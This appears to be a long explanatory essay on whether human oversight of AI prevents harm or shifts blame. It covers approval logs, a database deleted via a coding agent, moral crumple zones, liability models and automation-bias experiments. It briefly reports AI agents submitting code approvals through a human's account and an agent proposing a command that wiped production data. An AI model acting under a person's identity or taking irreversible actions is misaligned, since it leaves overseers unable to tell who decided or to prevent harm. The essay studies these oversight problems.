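# Human oversight of AI: preventing harm or assigning blame

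## What an oversight record can do before and after a harm

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means making people responsible for watching an AI system, checking its output and stepping in when something goes wrong. Companies that rely on it often record what those people do, using click logs, cameras pointed at drivers or signed statements. Such a record can help someone stop a harm, or prove afterward that a particular person failed to stop it.

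Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, to delete duplicates from a shared folder. The agent proposes deleting forty files. The worker glances at the request and clicks "approve", but one of the files was the only copy of a signed contract. The company's log entry for the approval shows the worker's name and the word "accept".

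Logs like this are an ordinary product. Anthropic's support article *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes one for Claude Cowork, an office agent built on the company's Claude models. An employer can have the agent send events to its own monitoring software, including whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already granted a permission that let it run automatically. According to Anthropic's technical reference for the log, the entry for a decision contains the user's email address, the time, the name of the software tool the agent requested, "accept" or "reject", and a code for where the decision came from. In current versions, the log always includes the email address but omits the text of the worker's request and the details of the agent's action unless the employer turns them on. Under the default settings, the company in the example would therefore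 have an entry that identified the worker but not the forty files.

The company could have used this log before the contract was deleted, because events arrive in real time and a security team can set alerts on them. If the log had shown two hundred approvals by this worker and no rejections, a manager might have asked whether the worker was reading the requests, removed the agent's access to contracts, or set up a nightly backup. An alert on the approval that led to the deletion would have helped less, since the deletion follows within seconds. Afterwards, an investigator can filter the same log by the identifier that links all events from a single request, reconstruct what the agent did, and identify the worker who approved it.

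Something close to this happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers data engineering courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an evening in February 2026 when he was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The agent was running Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. That file was on an old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive containing the old list, which replaced the current one, and then proposed removing everything on the list with one command. Grigorev had not noticed the replacement, found the proposal logical and let the command run. It deleted the live course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff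 restored the data 24 hours later.

In his reconstruction of that evening, Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault". He had been running the software with its permission checks switched off, and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he declined to blame it. The reconstruction also led him to add backups that survive the deletion of the database, turn on deletion protection, and decide that he alone would run destructive commands. A record that someone reads only after a harm may therefore help prevent the next one as well as assign blame.

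### A person watches the system, and a tool watches the person

The office example contains two layers of watching. The worker watches the agent, and the log watches the worker.

The overseer is the worker who is supposed to watch an AI system, check its output or step in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on brain scans and a radiologist decides what to do about it. A senior radiologist audits the decisions with the help of software that records the diagnoses, including the radiologist's work as well as the AI tool's.

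The user of an AI agent is often also its overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their users for approval as they work, so a person trying to get a job done must also judge whether each step is safe.

An automated system is usually said to have a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can override, what it does. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the model. These different origins may explain why people expect so much of the arrangement.

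The term "in the loop" also covers very different amounts of control. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use it only for people who take an active part in the system's operation. They call a supervisor who intervenes when necessary "on the loop", and people are "out of the loop" when the system runs without human intervention. They illustrate the range of control with a car's route planner, which might offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver at every stage, from the destination to the number of stops. A driver who can only refuse can prevent a bad journey but cannot improve the route. Control also depends on what the overseer sees. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one of its steps.

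An oversight tool is any camera, log, alert, approval prompt or dashboard that someone uses to watch an AI system or its overseer. Workplace oversight tools are part of electronic performance monitoring (EPM), the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Older examples of EPM include call recording and keystroke counting, and most have nothing to do with AI. The counterpart in cars is a driver monitoring system (DMS), a camera or sensor that estimates whether the driver is paying attention and gives a warning if not. It matters most in cars with partial automation, called Level 2 in the industry, where the system steers and controls speed but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

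Oversight tools record outward signs, such as where a driver's eyes are pointing or when someone clicks, and people have to infer attention or judgement from them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how far this inference can go wrong at a London finance start-up. GitHub, where the company's programmers store and review code, records an approval as an account, a version of the code, a status and a time. AI agents at the company were submitting approvals through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. Nobody could tell from the record whether Manji had read the change, accepted an agent's recommendation, or left the decision to the agent.

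### Protective oversight and blame-assignment oversight

Protective oversight mainly makes harm less likely or less severe, while blame-assignment oversight mainly determines who is held responsible for a harm and has little effect on whether it happens.

Both definitions are based on effects rather than motives, because motives are hard to prove and are a poor guide to results. A hospital may add a sign-off step out of real concern for patients, only for busy doctors to sign everything. A carmaker may install a camera mainly to strengthen its position in court and still wake drivers who are falling asleep.

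One tool can both prevent harm and help assign blame. A chime can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, and the stored record can later help a lawyer argue that the driver ignored six earlier chimes. The balance between these effects can differ between workplaces that use the same tool. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can end up protecting the system instead of the public, with the overseer becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. But if the prospect of blame makes people more careful, assigning it also helps prevent harm, and such oversight could count as protective by these definitions.

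In court, who answers for a harm depends partly on negligence and comparative fault. A person is negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and that failure harms someone to whom they owed care. Comparative fault divides responsibility for a harm among several parties by percentage. If a court sets the damages at $100,000 and puts 60 per cent of the fault on the overseer and 40 per cent on the maker of the system, then under the simplest form of the rule the overseer's side owes $60,000 and the maker $40,000. An approval log can be relevant to both negligence and the division of fault because it is evidence of what the overseer did and when. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, so a worker named in the log may lose their job over an approval without owing the injured party anything.

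### What someone would have to observe

People can investigate whether human oversight prevents harm or assigns blame by looking at its effects. They can check whether the overseer catches more of the system's errors, whether harms fall, who pays or faces punishment afterwards, and whether the record covers the system and the company as well as the person.

The catch rate is the share of a system's harmful errors that the overseer notices and stops in time. An approval log alone is not enough to calculate it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer rejects 15. The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, if all the rejected outputs were harmful, and zero if none were. The log shows 985 approvals and 15 rejections in both cases, so telling them apart requires independent knowledge of which outputs were harmful.

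In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) note that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the system may be good or the review may be a formality. They suggest measuring the average time reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system or refer a case upwards, and how many deliberately planted errors they detect. Because the number of planted errors is known, one can calculate the share that reviewers catch. The other measures are easier to collect but less informative, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case and still miss what is wrong with it. To learn whether a tool raises the catch rate, one also needs a comparison, such as similar reviewers working without it.

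A higher catch rate does not guarantee less harm. If a system makes 20 harmful errors and its reviewer catches 75 per cent of them, 5 get through. If the company, reassured by its reviewer, then gives the system twice as much work, it will make 40 harmful errors, and 8 will get through even if the catch rate rises to 80 per cent. Overseers can also cause harm by overruling a system that was right, which is why Gaube and colleagues count the risks of human intervention alongside those of the AI. Errors also vary in severity. Crashes, wrong diagnoses and lost files therefore need a separate count, relative to the miles driven or cases handled, with some measure of how bad each one was. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also lists the quality of the intervention and the outcome of the recovery as worth measuring, and treats an approval button alone as insufficient.

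Judgments, settlements, fines and dismissals show who paid or was punished for a harm. The useful comparison is between these people and those who could have prevented the harm, taking into account how much effort prevention would have taken and what they knew at the time.

An oversight record can cover too little to show whether a person or the AI made an error. Draft One, a product of the police-equipment company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the officer then signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that the officer reviewed it. EFF found that the AI's draft disappears as soon as the officer closes the window. If a false sentence in the report later harms a defendant,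 the signed acknowledgement remains, but there is no record beyond the officer's own memory of whether the officer or the AI wrote that sentence.

California's S.B. 524 addresses this gap. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. The officer must still sign to verify the facts, and the software must keep an audit trail that identifies its user. EFF explains that the saved draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts of the report the computer wrote.

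Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a fuller record, an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the system's recommendation to the decision, the action and its effects. Even that chain could leave out the company's own choices, such as how many cases an hour it expected a reviewer to clear, and any warnings about the system that its managers had already received.

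### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can explain why a watched overseer might catch more errors, or might simply take the blame for them, but not how often each happens. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring the true rate at which overseers catch errors, because the experimenter decides which outputs are wrong and can vary one condition at a time. However, participants often work for only about an hour on an invented task, and their jobs don't depend on it. Other experiments give people a description of an accident and ask whom they blame. These can isolate how the presence of a human overseer affects blame, although a volunteer's opinion is not equivalent to a court's verdict.

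Studies of electronically monitored workers are relevant to tools that monitor human overseers, because they can show whether monitoring changes how well people work and how they feel about it. Most of these workers were not overseeing an AI system, so applying the results to overseers requires further argument. Field studies of cameras that monitor drivers are closer to this case because they involve real risk on real roads. Serious crashes are rare, so researchers often have to count more frequent events, such as glances away from the road or hard braking. When a fleet introduces cameras and coaching together, their effects are hard to separate.

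Crash investigators can reconstruct a single event in great detail, including design decisions the driver knew nothing about, and court cases show who paid and which records the lawyers relied on. Both start from a harm, so they leave out crashes that a warning chime prevented. A collection of such cases will therefore be full of failed oversight even if oversight usually works. Company documents can show what a firm asks its reviewers to sign and how much time it gives them, but they can help show whether review prevents harm only if the firm has also counted the errors that got through.

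## Why oversight might shift blame, and why blame might still make people safer

Automation often takes control of a machine away from a person but leaves them just as responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the result after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

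### A crash that began with frozen sensors

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the flight computer switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control but no automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after a stall warning sounded, although the remedy for a stall is to point the nose down.

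The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

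French investigators found a combination of causes, including the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes the blame placed on pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, no certified component has malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

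The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have been able to correct it. But she objects to an explanation that stops there and ignores the people who chose the sensors, controls and training. She also credits automation with making air travel much safer overall. A system can therefore reduce harm and still cause the wrong people to be blamed for the accidents that remain.

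Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects operators to take the blame more often when an accident is sudden and highly publicised.

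Blame can also move back to the manufacturer. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount how Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system and evidence that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, leaving pilots with inadequate training materials. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. But most AI errors, such as a bad deletion approved by an office worker, will receive far less scrutiny than these crashes, which led to a congressional inquiry.

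### Rules that ask people to do what they cannot

Governments often require an official to review an algorithm's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People cannot reliably do the checking the policies require. As a result, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

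One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court described the program's assessment as one tool among others and said that a judge could rely on parts of it and reject the rest. This safeguard works only if judges can tell which parts are wrong. The court's own remedy was a warning about the program's limitations, but Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which such warnings had limited effects.

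A case from Michigan complicates Green's very broad claim about what people can do. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. But if it explains even half the gap, the reviewers protected many people. They also gave human approval to a process that was still wrong nearly half the time. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud, the kind of remedy Green distrusts.

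Green would instead require institutions to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight, and then win public approval. This would have forced Michigan to discover the 44 per cent figure before relying on its reviewers. It would also delay useful systems, and some evidence about reviewers may only be available once they are doing the job. Policymakers have mostly not taken this route. In May 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) described a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

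Crootof and colleagues think that policymakers rarely state what they want the human to do. They distinguish nine roles, and one person can fill several of them:

- **Corrective:** fixing the system's errors, including its biases.
- **Resilience:** taking over or stopping the system in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** giving reasons for a decision.
- **Dignitary:** sparing people the indignity of having a machine decide about them.
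- **Accountability:** being the person who answers for the outcome.
- **Stand-in:** showing that someone has done something about the risks of automation.
- **Friction:** slowing the system down.
- **"Warm body":** keeping a human in a job.
- **Interface:** linking the system to the people who use it.

Only the corrective, resilience and friction roles aim directly at preventing harm. A reviewer who does nothing to improve accuracy might still give a rejected applicant an understandable reason, which is valuable in itself. But Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill stand-in roles, where their presence serves as evidence of a safeguard whether or not they check anything.

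They also say it is fair to hold the human responsible only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, would have had trouble meeting these conditions. In 2017 the captain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed crew members at different stations to transfer the steering by accident. The on-screen notice of who was steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had the power to choose the mode but not the information needed to choose well. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

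### Moving liability to people outside the loop

If overseers lack control, the law could instead hold liable the people who have it. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes a statute that would shift liability to those who design an AI system, choose its data, test it and manage it in use. Tschider accepts that some humans in the loop are there to make the system work or reduce its risks, but argues that others serve as legal protection for its creator.

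A company sued over an injury can argue that the injured user was also careless. Under comparative fault, a successful argument reduces what the company owes. In the minority of American states that follow the older rule of contributory negligence, a user who was even slightly at fault may recover nothing. Asking users to supervise an AI system gives the company more chances to make this argument. Companies also write contracts that cap their liability or make the customer cover their losses. A person suing for negligence must usually show that the harm was foreseeable and explain what caused it, which is difficult when the system's workings are both secret and hard to interpret.

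Tschider illustrates the problem with an invented company, Casperillo Foods, which buys AI software to direct the machines that check the temperature and acidity of its products. Human operators watch the process and test some products by hand. Both the software and the operators miss a few undercooked products, and customers fall ill and sue Casperillo. Tschider would place more of the liability on the software's developer, who knows more about how the system can fail and sold it for this kind of use.

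Sometimes the right party to hold liable is the company that uses a system, not its developer. Suppose Casperillo had halved the number of hand tests to save money, against the developer's advice. Its managers would then have been in the best position to prevent the illness, even though they neither built the software nor watched the production line. Liability for people outside the loop makes most sense if it covers both companies.

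*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about current AI under the heading "Kick the Can". It describes organisations that leave their staff to decide how to fit a technology into risky work, without first analysing whether it belongs there. In the paper's example, a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that is unsafe for the patient, and the nurse takes the blame for not noticing. The paper contrasts this with a factory safety principle from 1915 that a machine should be unable to proceed until the worker has done whatever is essential to safety. The deletion protection that Grigorev added after losing a database follows similar reasoning, since it does not rely on someone spotting a bad command.

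The restatement adds little evidence about how common the problem is. Kroll and colleagues draw on Flight 447, the Chernobyl disaster and the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and Elish's article already includes two of the three. The crumple zone is well described as a mechanism, but the evidence for it comes from a small set of much-discussed accidents.

### Why blame can prevent harm

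Blame might make people safer because people who must pay for harm they carelessly cause have a reason to be careful beforehand. American courts often express the required level of care with Judge Learned Hand's formula. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to AI. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose an error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, so that P × L is $5,000. A firm is negligent if it refuses to spend $2,000 on a check that would prevent the error, but not if the check costs $8,000.

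The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the one that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Htin argues that for many AI failures this is the developer, because building a system that people can understand costs less than having every user compensate for one they cannot. If 10,000 users each spent ten hours a year checking for a certain error, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the checking would cost $5 million a year, so a developer who could remove the error for $1 million should do so.

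For other failures, the overseer is the person who can prevent the harm most easily. When an AI agent drafts an email containing confidential figures, the user may be the only person who knows that the recipient should not see them, and reading the draft takes a few seconds. Holding the user responsible for sending it unread is a sensible way to get people to read their emails. A rule that always excused the overseer would give users less reason to check for problems that only they can recognize.

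The same reasoning protects overseers who have an impossible job. Htin describes a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns that human vision cannot detect. A doctor cannot verify such a finding by looking harder, so the burden of verifying it is effectively infinite, and under the formula the doctor is not negligent for failing to do so. Critics of the crumple zone agree with Calabresi's rule on this point. Their dispute with it is mostly about the facts of who could have prevented a particular harm and how hard that would have been. Courts must decide those facts after the accident, when, Htin warns, hindsight can make a missing precaution look obvious.

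The economist Steven Shavell developed the formal theory of how liability affects care, and two of his results bear on overseers. First, damages deter people less when they have too little money to pay them, so holding a clerk liable for a $10 million error adds little deterrence. Second, liability for negligence gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a risky activity, because the firm owes nothing as long as it takes reasonable care. Strict liability does give it a reason, because the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. This matters when a company responds to having a reviewer by sending twice as much work through the system. Htin nevertheless prefers a reformed negligence rule, partly because strict liability might discourage innovation and open-source development.

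Insurance can pass these incentives on before anyone is hurt. A firm has a reason to adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums. Insurers also see patterns of failure across many firms. The commentary *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* grants that advocates who expect liability to produce a "race to the top" in AI safety "have a point".

There are reasons to hold someone responsible besides deterrence. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea that they call strict moral answerability. A person who puts an AI agent to work owes an explanation to those it affects, whether or not the person was at fault, because the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their example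 is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. If it sent a student's unpublished results to a journalist, she would owe the student an account of what she had told the agent about confidentiality, even if her instructions had been reasonable.

A person can owe someone an explanation without deserving punishment, and the overseer may not be the person who owes it. A nurse who missed a chatbot's error can tell the patient's family that the recommendation looked normal, but only the hospital's managers can explain why they bought the chatbot, what they knew about its errors, and how many patients they expected the nurse to see in an hour. People are answerable because they had an earlier chance to take precautions, so the managers are at least as answerable as the nurse.

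### What punishment does to reporting

Safety researchers have a practical objection to blaming operators, even for real mistakes. Sidney Dekker argues that people who expect punishment for honest mistakes stop reporting them, so the organisation loses the information it needs to prevent the next accident. The alternative, known as "just culture", protects people who report honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless or deliberate harm.

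Suppose a pharmacist approves a wrong dose suggested by an AI tool, notices an hour later and stops the delivery. The patient is unharmed and nobody else knows. If reporting the mistake brings a reprimand, the pharmacist has a strong reason to stay silent, and the hospital will not learn that its tool gets this dose wrong. The hospital will also underestimate the probability of harm, P in the Hand formula, so worthwhile precautions will seem unjustified.

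According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations that stay safe despite unreliable components tend to investigate failures to improve the system, rather than relying mainly on blaming individuals. These organisations still make clear who is accountable for each decision. The Navy's experience fits this pattern. After surveying its crews, it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical wheels and throttles, which suggests that it learned something from asking sailors about the equipment that it had not learned from charging the captain.

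Reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Engineers warned that cold weather made the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* more dangerous, but the launch went ahead and the shuttle was destroyed. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the test's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. In both cases the people with the information passed it on, and fear of liability might have made their superiors act on it. That is a reason to blame those who can act on a warning rather than those who give it.

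Just culture also requires someone to decide which mistakes are honest, and Dekker has stressed how much depends on who makes that decision. A reviewer who approves 200 outputs without reading them looks reckless, but if the company expected 200 approvals an hour, the reviewer was doing the job as designed. A manager who set that target is a poor judge of whether the reviewer's mistake was honest.

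Reporting and liability also conflict. Htin wants companies to report major AI failures, and perhaps near misses, to a central database. Developers could then no longer plead ignorance of the risks recorded there. The database would improve everyone's estimate of those risks, but it would also give a company a reason not to report its own failures, much as the pharmacist has a reason to stay silent.

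### A model of the firm's incentive

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the same overseer may both prevent harm and shift liability.

Let H be the expected yearly loss from an AI system's errors if nobody watches it. An overseer with catch rate c prevents cH of this loss and leaves (1 − c)H. Let s0 be the share of the loss that the firm pays when there is no overseer, and s1 the share it pays when there is one. The firm therefore expects to pay s0·H without an overseer and s1(1 − c)H with one. The difference is the firm's gain, before it pays for the overseer:

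H[c·s0 + (1 − c)(s0 − s1)]

The first term is the value of safety to the firm, which saves its share of the cost of any harm the overseer prevents. The second term is shifted liability, which is what the firm saves by paying a smaller share of the harm that still occurs.

Suppose the harm, H, is $1 million, the overseer prevents 20 per cent of it, and the firm's share of the loss falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. The firm saves $180,000 because there is less harm (the safety term) and $480,000 because it bears a smaller share of the remaining loss (the shifted liability), for a total of $660,000. If the overseer costs $300,000, the firm still gains $360,000, although the overseer prevents only $200,000 of harm. The loss borne by everyone else, including the victims and the overseer, rises from $100,000 to $560,000.

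The firm also has too little reason to make the overseer better at the job. Raising the catch rate from 20 to 80 per cent would prevent another $600,000 of harm, but the firm pays for only 30 per cent of the remaining harm, so it would save just $180,000. Suppose the improvement costs $400,000, perhaps to hire more reviewers so that each handles fewer cases. The total benefit would exceed the cost, but the firm would lose money.

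| | No overseer | Overseer catches 20% | Overseer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of oversight | $0 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Remaining harm | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $900,000 |
| Cost to the firm if an overseer cuts its share to 30% | $900,000 | $540,000 | $760,000 |
| Cost to the firm if its share stays at 90% | $900,000 | $1,020,000 | $880,000 |

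If having an overseer reduces the firm's share of the loss, the firm's cheapest choice is the weak overseer, which is the worst option overall. If its share stays at 90 per cent, its cheapest choice is the effective overseer, which is also the best option overall. A court could make the effective overseer the cheapest choice by refusing to reduce the firm's share when the overseer lacked the power, information, judgment or time to prevent the harm.

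The model assumes that blame doesn't change the overseer's catch rate, which a defender of deterrence would dispute. The $300,000 overseer becomes worthwhile for everyone once the catch rate passes 30 per cent. If fear of blame raised the rate from 20 to 35 per cent at no extra cost, the overseer would prevent more harm than they cost, even while shifting liability away from the firm. Fear will change little if the overseer misses errors because they are invisible or the workload is too heavy. The model also leaves out lost reports, which could increase H over time by hiding errors the firm might have fixed.

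How far the firm's share falls depends partly on who the overseer is. An employer liable for its employees' work may owe just as much even if one of them appears by name in a log, though the entry may still help it defend its reputation. Blame shifts more easily when the overseer is a customer, such as a driver supervising a car's automation or a business that has bought AI software. The maker also doesn't pay for the customer's time, and in the example it would keep the full $660,000.

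## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether overseers who can change a system's output improve it or make it worse. In 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each high-school student, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

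The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. Unchanged estimates missed the true rank by 17.4 percentiles on average, compared with 18.0 when people could adjust them. The reviewers altered 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they altered only 60 per cent of the estimates with large errors, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and changed those with large errors by less. Being able to adjust the estimates also made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the predictions they submitted.

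These reviewers had little basis for catching errors, because they had the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether a prediction was right. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, both the model and the reviewer would underestimate the student. A teacher who knew the student might have spotted the error.

### When a person improves on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23).

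The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both where people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, so the AI alone would have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

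These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so a typical reviewer would probably now lower average accuracy on many more tasks. That is not always a reason to remove the reviewer, because one who introduces ten trivial mistakes but stops a fatal one still prevents serious harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims: detecting errors, taking over when the system reaches its limits, and "synergy", the most demanding, which means performance that exceeds both the person's and the AI's.

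Human oversight may also be meant to prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third chose without AI, a third received advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

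Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI and men when they used the discriminatory system. The fair system removed the gender gap but not their bias over nationality. Participants often overruled both systems, partly to suit their own preferences, although most would have earned more money by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than blind trust.

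EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers who have no particular reason to prevent it. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, not on whether they treated applicants equally. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. An employer could give them that guidance and check whether they followed it.

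### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by comparing people's decisions with and without advice that the researchers know is wrong.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experience protects people from automation bias.

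Training in the use of AI did not stop doctors from relying on wrong AI suggestions in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half the doctors received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

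The doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about twice that. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

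People can show automation bias and still benefit from the AI overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted radiographic images before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong; among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Based on the figures for all participants, the AI would raise average accuracy unless it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. A hospital could therefore have good reason to adopt the AI, even though staff would do worse on the cases where they needed to overrule it.

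### How errors get past a reviewer

Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for effective oversight. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. Recent experiments, several of them with AI agents, show how these conditions can go unmet.

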